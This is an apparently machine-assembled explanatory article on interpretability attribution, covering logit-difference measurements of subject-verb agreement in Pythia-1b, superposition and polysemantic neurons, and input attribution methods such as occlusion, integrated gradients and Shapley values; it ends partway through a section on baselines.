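# How interpretability methods trace a model's behaviour to data, circuits and feature directions

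## The behaviour to be explained and the parts it can be traced to

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets automatically. The trained network then writes text or labels images by steps that its developers did not design and mostly cannot describe. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to describe those steps. Within it, attribution means working out what is responsible for a particular thing the network does. The cause may be words in the input, training data, a part of the network, or a pattern spread over many parts.

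Before applying any attribution method, researchers must define exactly what counts as the behaviour and decide what kind of thing it can be attributed to. They call each such thing a *unit* and its share of the responsibility an *attribution score*.

### How a transformer arrives at its next word

A network's *weights* are the numbers set during training. They stay fixed afterwards, whatever the input. *Activations* are the intermediate numbers the network computes as it turns a particular input into an output, so they differ from sentence to sentence. A language model takes in a series of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

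Training uses text whose continuation is already known. At each position, the *training loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability shrinks. The *gradient* of the loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. Training moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this on fresh text many thousands of times. Researchers can also hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of an output with respect to an activation or an input, as most of the attribution methods that need less compute do.

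Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each token enters as a vector, and the layers keep adding to it. The running total is the *residual stream*. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, lightly adapted, layer $i$ computes

$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + b^{(i)}$$

where $a$ comes from the layer's attention heads and $b$ from its MLP (multilayer perceptron). An *attention head* moves information between positions: it computes how much weight to give each earlier token, then adds a transformed mixture of what it reads there to the current position. The MLP works on one position at a time. Each of its *neurons* takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, passes it through a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector back in proportion to the result. Pythia-1b, a small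 open model that researchers often study, has 16 layers, each with 8 heads and 8,192 MLP neurons. That makes 128 heads and about 131,000 neurons.

After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into *logits*, one raw score per vocabulary token. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the sum of the results gives the probabilities. Each logit is close to a linear function of the residual stream, though a normalisation step keeps it from being exactly linear. The stream is a sum that includes the output of every head and neuron, so each of them adds its own amount to the logit of "are" or "is".

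### From "it knows grammar" to one number

Nobody can trace "the model has learned English grammar" to anything. "It makes verbs agree with their subjects" is better, but still covers endlessly many sentences. The usual next step is to fix a prompt and two competing continuations. One item in the agreement benchmark of Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, is the fragment "The parents", after which a competent model should favour "are" over "is". The *counterfactual input* is "The parent", which differs in one respect and should reverse the answer. The *behaviour measurement*, the single number that stands for the behaviour, is then

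$$m(x) = \text{logit}(\text{are} \mid x) - \text{logit}(\text{is} \mid x)$$

A model that gets both cases right has a positive $m$ on "The parents" and a negative $m$ on "The parent". The number is easy to read, because both probabilities share the same denominator and it cancels:

$$m(x) = \log \frac{p(\text{are} \mid x)}{p(\text{is} \mid x)}$$

A value of 2.3 means "are" is about ten times as probable as "is". *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of gap in Pythia-1b on 32 pairs of bare subjects, such as "The guard" and "The guards", with several verbs. The average was 6.49 in favour of the correct form, or odds of roughly 660 to 1. When another noun came between the subject and the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors", the average dropped to 3.48, or about 32 to 1.

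The choice of counterfactual input determines which part of a behaviour an experiment can explain. A model's activations on "The parents" also reflect that the text is English, that the noun refers to people and that a verb may come next. Knocking out a component that handles any of this could disturb the output. Comparing with "The parent" holds nearly all of it constant and changes the grammatical number. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, make the same point with "The Colosseum is in". Copying activations into that run from "The Louvre is in" picks out the parts of the model that handle the landmark, while copying them from an Italian version of the sentence picks out the parts that handle language. Neither pair fully explains how the model answers "Rome", and comparing "The parents" with "The parent" likewise reveals little about why the model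 expects a verb at all.

The formula for $m$ is also a choice, and researchers have not settled on one. *Beyond Patching* (2026) uses almost the same task ("The author" against "The authors") but reverses the subtraction, which changes only the sign. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes a broader version that subtracts the summed logits of all plural verbs from those of all singular verbs. It also gives a version in probabilities. This change matters more because, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Measured in probability, a component that always adds the same amount to a logit would therefore look trivial in one sentence and decisive in another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that, in experiments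 on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the last token of the subject looked much more important when measured by probability than by logit difference.

Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most when measurements disagree, but they point out a flaw in it. On "The parent" the model strongly favours "is", so $m$ is well below zero. An intervention that just breaks the model pushes all probabilities towards equality, so $m$ rises towards zero as if something had restored the plural. Looking at the two logits separately exposes this. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) notes that probabilities are also useful because they show how the chosen words compare with the rest of the vocabulary. A model could favour "are" over "is" while ranking both below a hundred other words. Another option is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the whole output distribution before and after an intervention.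 It registers every change in that distribution, including many that have no bearing on agreement.

### What can receive a share of the responsibility

With $m$ fixed, there are at least five kinds of unit to divide it among, and each goes with a different question.

| Unit | Question about "The parents" and "are" | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Input token | Which words in the prompt did the output depend on? | Two words |
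| Training example | Which texts gave the model this behaviour? | Everything in the training data |
| Component | Which heads, MLP layers or neurons computed the answer? | 128 heads and about 131,000 neurons in Pythia-1b |
| Direction | Which vector in activation space carried "the subject is plural"? | No fixed list |
| Weight piece | Which part of what the model learned does this work, here and on other inputs? | Depends on how one splits the weights |

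Training examples explain how a behaviour arose, whereas the other units explain how the finished model produces it. One explanation can leave out what the other shows, as with the circuit, or small part of the network, that handles subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1b. Yao and colleagues examined copies of the model saved during training. After 2,000 of 143,000 steps, it already handled 99.0% of their test pairs correctly, and two attention heads in layer 15 carried nearly all the information about grammatical number. By step 18,000 a head in layer 13 had become the most important, and it remained so until the end of training, while the behaviour hardly changed. A list of influential examples would not show this move between heads, and the texts the model learned from could not be read off a diagram of the final circuit. The texts that first taught Pythia-1b agreement are therefore not necessarily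 the ones that shaped its final mechanism.

The units inside the model overlap heavily. A neuron's activation is one coordinate of an activation vector. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) describes a direction as a weighted combination of such coordinates, so a single neuron is the special case in which only one coefficient is nonzero. The survey also describes the choice between units as a trade-off between how fine they are and how many there are. A researcher can test 128 heads one by one in an afternoon, but can't test every direction in a space of 2,048 dimensions, because there are infinitely many.

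Heads and neurons are convenient units because the architecture already defines them. But Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, doubt that they are sensible units to divide a model into, because individual neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things and some representations seem to span more than one layer. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has dimensions. Sharkey and colleagues also distinguish explaining one particular decision from explaining how a model solves a general class of problems. Scores for the tokens of a single prompt suit the first aim, while weight pieces are attractive for the second because the weights do not change from prompt to prompt.

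### Three techniques in common

Different research communities grew up around these units, each with its own vocabulary. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that much of the separation is accidental. They consider attribution to inputs, to training data and to components. In each case a method takes an output $f(x)$ and assigns a score to every unit, and in each case, they say, the methods draw on the same three techniques: perturbation, gradients and fitted linear approximations. (They call the first kind "feature attribution", a common but awkward name, since interpretability researchers also use *feature* for a property that the network represents internally. *Input attribution* avoids the clash.)

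Perturbation means changing a unit and measuring how far the result moves. Changing "The guard" to "The guards" moves the average gap in Pythia-1b from +6.49 to −6.49. Components can be perturbed too. When Yao and colleagues replaced the output of the layer-13 head with its average over many sentences, the gap on their sentences with an intervening noun fell from 3.48 to 1.15. Perturbing a training example means removing it and training the whole model again, which takes far more compute than the one extra run of the model needed for a token or a head.

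Changing one unit at a time also misses interactions between units. If two heads both carry the subject's number and either is sufficient, removing just one changes nothing, so both appear unimportant. Shapley values, from game theory, address this by averaging a unit's effect over all possible subsets of the other units. Since $n$ units have $2^n$ subsets, researchers approximate the values in practice.

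Gradients replace the experiment with a forecast. Let $a$ be a neuron's activation on "The parents" and $a'$ its activation on "The parent". The estimated effect of swapping one for the other, in the form that Marks and colleagues use, is

$$\Delta m \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a' - a)$$

Suppose the activation is 3 on the plural and 1 on the singular, and the slope is 0.5. The swap should then lower $m$ by about 1. Two forward runs and one backward pass give such an estimate for every neuron, without a separate run for each. The estimate can be wrong because it assumes the slope measured at one point stays constant, while the network's response may curve. Marks and colleagues found the estimates accurate for most of the units they scored, but too low in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream.

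For training data, the slopes are the gradients of the loss with respect to the weights. If the gradients for a training text and a test sentence point the same way, a training step on the text also lowers the loss on the sentence. Influence functions refine this comparison by accounting for the loss's curvature.

The remaining technique fits a simple model to the complicated one. One switches off a random selection of units, records $m$, repeats this many times with other selections, and fits

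$$m \approx w_0 + \sum_k w_k z_k$$

where $z_k$ is 1 if unit $k$ was present and 0 if it was not. The coefficient $w_k$ becomes the unit's score. LIME does this with parts of an input, COAR with components, and Datamodels with training examples, where every data point for the regression requires a model trained on a different subset.

The parallel describes the methods' procedures well but is looser as a way to classify them. Zhang and colleagues themselves observe that LIME and Datamodels can also be seen as perturbation methods, since both collect their data by removing things. A gradient is likewise the limiting case of a very small perturbation. They also concede that methods for different units compute gradients for different purposes. A reader who knows that two methods both use gradients can therefore infer something about their compute requirements and likely errors, but little about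 whether their scores measure the same thing.

Zhang and colleagues discuss several objections. One is that the three areas have progressed well separately and that each is naturally compared with different methods. For example, data attribution is compared with other ways of selecting training data, and component attribution with methods for pruning networks. They agree that studying the areas separately has benefits, but reply that a common view can exist alongside this. Another objection is that researchers already sort methods in other ways, such as by whether a method needs access to the model's insides. They answer that this sorting cannot cover all three areas because component attribution always needs that access. A related objection is that each community means something different by "attribution", but they regard this as compatible with their position. The strongest objection is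 that some methods fit none of the three techniques. They accept this, give examples including simulators of training and sparse autoencoders, and claim only to cover most of the representative methods.

### Where directions fit

The three-way division has no separate heading for directions, and sparse autoencoders are a leading way of finding them. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Zhang and colleagues do not count this method as component attribution in the strict sense, because it creates new units rather than scoring existing ones. Once the dictionary exists, however, its entries can be treated as components like any others.

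The arithmetic hardly changes. Marks and colleagues write an activation vector as

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i f_i \mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}$$

where $\mathbf{v}_i$ is a direction, $f_i$ its strength on the current input, $\mathbf{b}$ a constant and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ whatever the dictionary failed to rebuild. By the chain rule, the slope of $m$ with respect to $f_i$ is the gradient at $\mathbf{x}$ projected onto $\mathbf{v}_i$, and multiplying it by the change in $f_i$ between "The parents" and "The parent" gives the direction's score. The leftover needs a score too. In their autoencoders it made up 1–15% of the variance in the activations, and a method that ignored it would credit the named directions with too much.

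Researchers can also find a direction through a targeted search. Yao and colleagues used their sentence pairs to train a single direction inside the 256-dimensional output of the layer-13 head, then swapped only the value along it between singular and plural sentences. This produced about 71% of the effect of changing the subject, compared with 68% from swapping the head's entire output. Swapping the other 255 dimensions did almost nothing. In this case the direction is a better unit than the head that contains it, but the search needed pairs that already isolated grammatical number. A sparse autoencoder doesn't need such pairs, but the researcher must then work out what each direction stands for.

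## Superposition and polysemantic neurons

Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated properties. Researchers therefore can't read a model neuron by neuron, and have to search for directions like the one that carries grammatical number in Pythia-1b. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, report that neurons with one clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models. They attribute this to *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the feature directions have to overlap. Polysemanticity and superposition are not interchangeable terms, because a layer can have polysemantic neurons without any superposition.

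### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Most of the theory starts from an additive model. Suppose a layer's activations form a vector $h$ with $D$ coordinates, and $N$ features have strengths $f_1, \dots, f_N$ on the current input. Then

$$h = \sum_i f_i w_i$$

where $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. The sum looks like the one for sparse autoencoders, but those directions are estimates, whereas here the network has them by assumption. A *decoder* is any procedure that takes $h$ and returns estimates of the strengths. The simplest is a linear readout, which takes the dot product of $h$ with one fixed vector per feature. If the directions have length 1 and the readout for feature $i$ uses $w_i$ itself, the result is

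$$w_i \cdot h = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j \,(w_i \cdot w_j)$$

Everything after $f_i$ is *interference*, the error that other features add. It disappears when the directions are at right angles, but a space of $D$ dimensions has room for only $D$ such directions.

If two features in two neurons have directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, each neuron responds to one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees, to about $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(-0.71, 0.71)$, makes each neuron respond to both features. The neurons are now polysemantic, but the directions are still at right angles and a linear readout still recovers both strengths exactly. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use this case to distinguish polysemanticity, which depends on the axes, from superposition, which depends on the angles between features and so is unaffected by rotation. They adopt a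 definition of superposition from Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, which requires that each feature overlap with another and that a single decoder recover all of them to a stated accuracy. Without the recovery condition, any set of overlapping directions would qualify, even a thousand of them in a plane.

The coordinate axes matter in some layers but not others. In the hidden layer of an MLP, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with the neuron axes. Elhage and colleagues call this a *privileged basis*. The residual stream has no privileged basis, because rotating it and undoing the rotation in the weights that read from it would leave the model's output unchanged. Polysemanticity is therefore unsurprising in a residual stream coordinate but needs more explanation in an MLP neuron.

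### Three features in two dimensions

The effects of overlap are easiest to see in a case small enough to work out by hand. Let features A, B and C have the directions

$$w_A = (1, 0), \quad w_B = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad w_C = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

Three vectors of length 1 in a plane can be arranged so that any two are 120 degrees apart and have a dot product of $-0.5$. The ReLU function, which many networks use as their nonlinearity, replaces negative numbers with zero.

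| Active features (strength 1) | $h$ | Linear readouts of A, B, C | After a ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one of A, B and C is active, the ReLU removes the interference completely, so two numbers are enough for three features that are never active together. When A and B are both active, each lowers the other's readout to 0.5, and the ReLU doesn't correct this because both readouts are positive. When all three are active, they cancel out, and $h$ is the same as when no features are active.

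Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate the same three vectors with red, green and blue. A dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) maps to the same point as a salmon with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3), so no decoder can tell them apart. But if at most two of the three colours can be present, each point corresponds to exactly one mixture. A decoder that worked out which two features were present could therefore recover A and B at their full strength of 1. In that case, the readouts of 0.5 are due to a poor decoder rather than lost information.

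Suppose a researcher ablates the first coordinate by setting it to zero. On an input with only A, $h$ goes from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 0)$ and A disappears, which looks like a clean result. But on an input with only B, B's readout falls from 1 to 0.75. With both active, A's readout drops from 0.5 to 0 while B's rises from 0.5 to 0.75, because removing A's interference raises B's readout more than the damage to B lowers it.

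The first coordinate is A's direction, so ablating the neuron is the same as ablating A's feature direction. This still affects B because part of B lies along that direction too. The loss to B is the square of the overlap, here $0.5^2 = 0.25$, so an overlap of 0.1 would give a loss of only 1%. In a real layer, though, a direction may overlap slightly with thousands of others. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) makes the general point that changing one feature inevitably disturbs those that share its directions. An ablation score for A can therefore include some of B's contribution to the measured behaviour.

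Overlap also links features during training. Let $v$ be a trainable linear readout for A that starts out equal to $w_A$, and let the next training example contain only B. The correct value for A is 0, but the readout is $v \cdot w_B = -0.5$. If the loss is half the squared error, its gradient with respect to $v$ is the error times the activation, $-0.5\,w_B$. A step with learning rate $\eta$ then turns $v$ into $w_A + 0.5\eta\, w_B$, and on an input with only A the readout becomes

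$$(w_A + 0.5\eta\, w_B) \cdot w_A = 1 - 0.25\eta$$

An example that did not contain A lowered A's readout by $0.25\eta$. With orthogonal features, the error would have been zero and nothing would have changed. A ReLU after the readout would also have prevented the change here by turning $-0.5$ into the correct 0, but it would not prevent a change if the overlap were positive. So a method that traces A's readout back to training data may correctly report influence from texts unrelated to A. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) uses feature interference to explain why further training on one task can make a language model worse at others.

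### Why sparse features can share dimensions

Elhage and colleagues tested whether training alone would produce such arrangements. They used synthetic features that were zero most of the time and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. They trained a small network to compress these features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them with a linear readout, a constant offset (the *bias*) and a ReLU. The loss weighted some features more heavily than others.

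How many of the five features the network kept in its two dimensions depended on sparsity, the share of the time a feature is zero. When features were rarely zero, the network gave each of the two most important its own dimension and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. A network without the final ReLU never kept more features than it had dimensions.

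The loss explains why. For the purely linear network it behaves like

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i \left(1 - |w_i|^2\right)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j \,(w_j \cdot w_i)^2$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The left-hand sum falls as the network represents more features, and the right-hand sum grows as they overlap. In a linear network the gain from an extra feature never exceeds the cost of fitting it in. A ReLU makes negative overlap free whenever only one feature is active, and a slightly negative bias does the same for small positive overlaps, though it also shrinks the real signals. What remains is mostly the cost of features being active together. If each is active with probability $p$, a given pair coincides with probability $p^2$, while the benefit of representing a feature is proportional to $p$. As features become rarer, the cost falls faster than the benefit.

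Shi and colleagues work this out exactly for two features in one dimension. Each feature is independently 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and their directions are $+1$ and $-1$, so $h = f_1 - f_2$. The decoder estimates $f_1$ as $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and $f_2$ as $\text{ReLU}(-h)$. It is wrong only when both features are active and cancel, so the total expected squared error is $2p^2$. Storing one feature perfectly and always estimating the other as zero gives an error of $p$. At $p = 0.01$, sharing the dimension makes the error 50 times smaller.

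At that sparsity, the ReLU decoder recovers about 99% of each feature's variance. The best linear decoder recovers 50%, however rare the features are, because it receives only the difference between two equally variable features and cannot separate them. Researchers often test for a feature with a *probe*, a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to read a named property from activations. A poor score from a linear probe therefore doesn't show that the feature is absent.

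The arrangements also obey a budget. Scherlis and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity that a feature receives as

$$C_i = \frac{|w_i|^4}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

A feature at right angles to all others has capacity 1, and the capacities add up to at most the number of dimensions. In the triangle, each of the three features has capacity $1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3$, so the total is 2, the number of dimensions. In this model, important features get a full dimension, unimportant ones get none, and those in between share dimensions if they are sparse enough.

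None of these networks had a privileged basis. When Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer of a network with ten features and five neurons, superposition and polysemanticity appeared together. When features were active at least half the time, every neuron represented one feature. Between 8% and 50%, some neurons represented one feature and others several. At 5–8%, all five neurons were polysemantic, and at 4% or less, each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons. This is the best demonstration that superposition can cause polysemanticity, though the data were artificial and the features independent.

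Features in real data tend to occur together. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks to compress lists of the words that appear in internet texts, and found that overlap between correlated features can help the networks reconstruct them. The networks formed clusters of related words and ring-shaped arrangements like those in real language models, which the standard account did not explain. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that language models use overlap to encode how features are related. If so, some of what looks like error in the triangle example is information, and an intervention on one feature would affect related ones even in a model with more dimensions than it needs.

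### How much room features need

The number of dimensions needed to represent $N$ features depends mainly on the decoder and on $k$, the number of features active at once. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, ask how many dimensions a linear decoder needs to be accurate to within $\epsilon$ for every combination of $k$ active features. They choose random directions that overlap by less than $\epsilon / k$, so $k$ active features together add at most $\epsilon$ of interference. This takes on the order of $k^2 \log N$ dimensions, and they prove that no arrangement of directions works with far fewer.

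Their proof also covers readout vectors that differ from the feature directions. Each readout vector must be nearly orthogonal to the other features' directions, but the directions themselves may overlap. For example, if "cat" and "happy" have overlapping directions, a readout vector for "cat" that is orthogonal to "happy" still reads "cat" perfectly. This does not work for feature A in the triangle, because no nonzero vector in the plane is orthogonal to both B and C.

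A decoder that searches for a sparse set of strengths that would produce $h$ needs only about $k \log(N/k)$ dimensions, a classical result from compressed sensing. Going from 10 to 100 active features multiplies the required width by roughly 100 for the linear readout but by roughly 10 for the sparse search. In both cases, the required width grows only logarithmically with the total number of features $N$, so for a fixed $k$, $N$ can grow exponentially with the width.

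The next layer of a network does something in between, since it applies a linear map and then a simple nonlinearity. Garg and colleagues prove that adding a bias and a nonlinearity barely helps if decoding must succeed on every input. It helps in the two-feature example because that example averages over inputs, and the bad one is rare. Ivanitskiy and colleagues analyse both situations for a ReLU decoder that only has to identify which features are active. It succeeds on nearly all random patterns with up to about $D / \log N$ active features, but it succeeds on *every* pattern only up to about $\sqrt{D}$. Trained toy networks seem to follow the higher limit. In *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), the width at which they begin to represent all their features grows with the number of active features in the same way as in the compressed-sensing formula.

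Storing features is of little use unless later layers can compute with them, for instance by working out whether two are active at once. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, show that computing with features takes far more dimensions than storing them. If a network design can compute any list of $M$ such "A and B" outputs, in any order, just by changing its weights, then those weights must distinguish between $M!$ possible orders, which takes at least about $M \log M$ bits. A layer with $D$ neurons has about $D^2$ weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits and the number of layers is fixed, $D$ must be at least about $\sqrt{M \log M}$. For a million outputs, ignoring constant factors, that means roughly 4,500 neurons to compute them and about 20 dimensions to store them. *Compressed Computation* (2025) concludes that models probably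 face strong pressure to fit computation into as few neurons as possible. The bound applies to designs that must be able to handle any list, and as Shi and colleagues stress, a single fixed task may need far fewer neurons.

It is less clear whether training finds such shared computations. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Braun and colleagues trained a network of 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. The network did better than it would have by handling 50 features perfectly and ignoring the rest. But Bhagat and colleagues later found that the task also mixed the features together, and that the advantage vanished when they removed the mixing. On the corrected task, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that a network trained with the usual squared error ignored half the features. When they used the fourth power of the error instead, each feature used 5 to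 7 neurons and each neuron served 10 to 12 features, though the outputs were about a fifth too small. Small networks can therefore learn to compute in superposition, but in this case only under an unusual loss.

Overlap between features also creates unwanted connections between them, which Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call *interference weights* in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. They consider these weights a central obstacle to describing how a model works across all inputs, and say they turned to explaining single prompts mainly to avoid them.

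### The evidence in trained models

Researchers disagree about how far this applies to large language models. Ivanitskiy and colleagues see ample evidence of superposition in practice, while Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, say it remains a hypothesis for large language models.

Much of the disagreement concerns sparse autoencoders. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained them on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model then in commercial use, with dictionaries of up to 34 million directions. Fewer than 300 directions were active on an average token, which is consistent with the sparse features the theory describes. *Representational Capacity* (2026) treats the result as direct evidence of superposition, because millions of directions cannot all be orthogonal in a space with far fewer dimensions.

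The geometry is correct, but Templeton and colleagues chose the sizes of their dictionaries themselves. About 65% of the entries in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, and some of the others may be near-duplicates. Barez and colleagues add that such methods can find interpretable directions even where there is no superposition. The size of a dictionary is therefore weak evidence of how many features the model has.

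Some evidence does not depend on such dictionaries. Shi and colleagues describe work by Gurnee and colleagues on early layers of the Pythia models, where single neurons responded to a particular compound word and also to unrelated phrases. For one compound, the summed activations of three such neurons identified it almost perfectly. Superposition predicts this pattern, though Gurnee and colleagues did not try to show that there were more features than neurons.

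In another test, based on model size, Liu and colleagues predicted from a toy model that the loss due to interference should shrink in proportion to 1/width, an exponent of 1. A fit to open language models gave 0.91. They treated each vocabulary token as a feature and examined only the output layer. Overlap is unavoidable there because a vocabulary normally has many more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, but this is little evidence about the layers in between.

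*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) estimates the amount of superposition in each layer of a network. It calculates the effective number of features from how evenly activity is spread over a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, then divides by the number of neurons. In toy models, the result correlates at 0.94 with the true value. In Pythia-70M, it peaks in the early MLP layers. In networks trained on algorithmic tasks, it stays at or below one feature per neuron, probably because the inputs are not sparse. For real language models, the accuracy of the estimate is limited by the quality of the autoencoder.

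Polysemantic neurons are even weaker evidence of superposition, because they have other known causes besides rotation. Lecomte and colleagues studied networks with enough neurons for every feature to have its own. Random starting weights sometimes assigned several features to one neuron, and training that favoured sparse activity kept them there. Noise can also make neurons polysemantic by leading a network to store features redundantly. One source of such noise is dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. But Bereska and colleagues found that dropout reduces superposition, so it may have opposite effects on superposition and polysemanticity.

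Researchers can also misread neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the inputs that most strongly activate a random direction form a coherent pattern about as often as those for a real neuron. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has yet measured how much each of these causes contributes in a trained model. A researcher who finds a polysemantic neuron therefore can't tell from its responses alone whether better axes would separate the features or still leave them interfering.

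## Tracing an output to parts of the input

Input attribution divides a measurement of the model's behaviour among the words of the prompt. It needs no theory of features or neurons, because a reader already knows what the words are. For the prompt "The parents", it assigns "The" and "parents" each a share of $m$, the logit difference between "are" and "is".

### From deleting words to averaging slopes

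The most direct method is *occlusion*, which began in image recognition with grey squares placed over parts of a picture. For text, the researcher deletes or blanks out one token and measures the drop:

$$s_i = m(x) - m(x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $x_{\setminus i}$ is the prompt without token $i$. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, blank out a token by zeroing its *embedding*, the vector that represents the token in the model's input. A prompt of $n$ tokens takes $n + 1$ runs of the model.

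Occlusion measures a real change in the output, but a prompt with part of it removed may be unlike anything in the training data, and the output can shift for that reason alone. Like any method that changes one unit at a time, occlusion also misses redundancy. In "These parents", suppose $m$ is 4 if at least one of the two plural words is present and 0 otherwise. Deleting either word leaves $m$ at 4, so both words score 0.

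*Gradient times input* replaces the deletion with an estimate. If $e_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, its score is

$$s_i = \frac{\partial m}{\partial e_i} \cdot e_i$$

This is the drop that setting $e_i$ to zero would cause if the slope stayed constant. One forward and one backward pass give the scores of all tokens.

The slope often does not stay constant. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the problem with a network that has a single input:

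$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, then *saturates*, staying flat for larger $x$. At $x = 2$ the slope is 0, so gradient times input gives $2 \times 0 = 0$, even though setting the input to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

Their remedy, *integrated gradients*, averages the slope along a straight line from a *baseline* $x'$, which stands for the absence of the input, to the actual input:

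$$s_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The slope is 1 for the first half of the path from baseline 0 to $x = 2$ and 0 for the second half. The average slope is 0.5, so the score is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, which equals the rise in the output. A token's score is the sum of the scores of its embedding's coordinates. The formula also works for internal activations.

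The exact scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called *completeness*. In practice, a sum over a finite number of steps approximates the integral, and researchers can use completeness to check the approximation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation model.

*Shapley values* handle redundancy by adding the words in every possible order and averaging what each contributes on arrival. If $v(S)$ is the measurement when only the tokens in $S$ are present, the score is

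$$s_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

In "These parents", whichever word comes first raises $m$ from 0 to 4 and the other adds nothing, so each scores 2.

Shapley values are also complete, but they can differ from integrated gradients. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 3)$, integrated gradients gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0, because $x_1$ is the smaller number all along the straight path from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each input 0.5, because changing either one alone from its baseline value leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these answers somewhat subjective, but they argued that integrated gradients follows uniquely from a short list of reasonable requirements. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated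 Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports counterexamples to that argument and proves uniqueness under four other lists of requirements.

| Method | Cost for $n$ tokens | Cost for 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | $n + 1$ forward passes | 101 |
| Gradient times input | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | 1 of each |
| Integrated gradients | One forward and backward pass per step | Usually 20–300 of each |
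| Shapley values, exact | $2^n$ forward passes | About $10^{30}$ |
| Shapley values, sampled | About $n$ forward passes per ordering | About 100 per ordering |

Scoring combinations of words also takes many model runs. According to *ProxySPEX* (2025), an earlier method called SPEX needs about 20,000 runs to find interactions among up to five parts of a 100-part input. ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many because it uses the fact that when several words interact, smaller groups of them usually do too.

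When the measurement is a property of text that the model samples at random, $v(S)$ changes from one run to the next. *llmSHAP* (2025) found that averaging repeated samples makes the scores more stable but does not make them add up again. Storing one answer per subset makes them add up, but it also makes the model look less random than it is. A logit difference avoids the problem because it involves no sampling.

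### What counts as absent

In the saturation example, the score depends on the baseline even when the function and the input stay the same. With a baseline of 0, the score is 1. With a baseline of 0.5, the output rises only from 0.5 to 1, so the score is 0.5. With a baseline of 1 or more, the score is 0.

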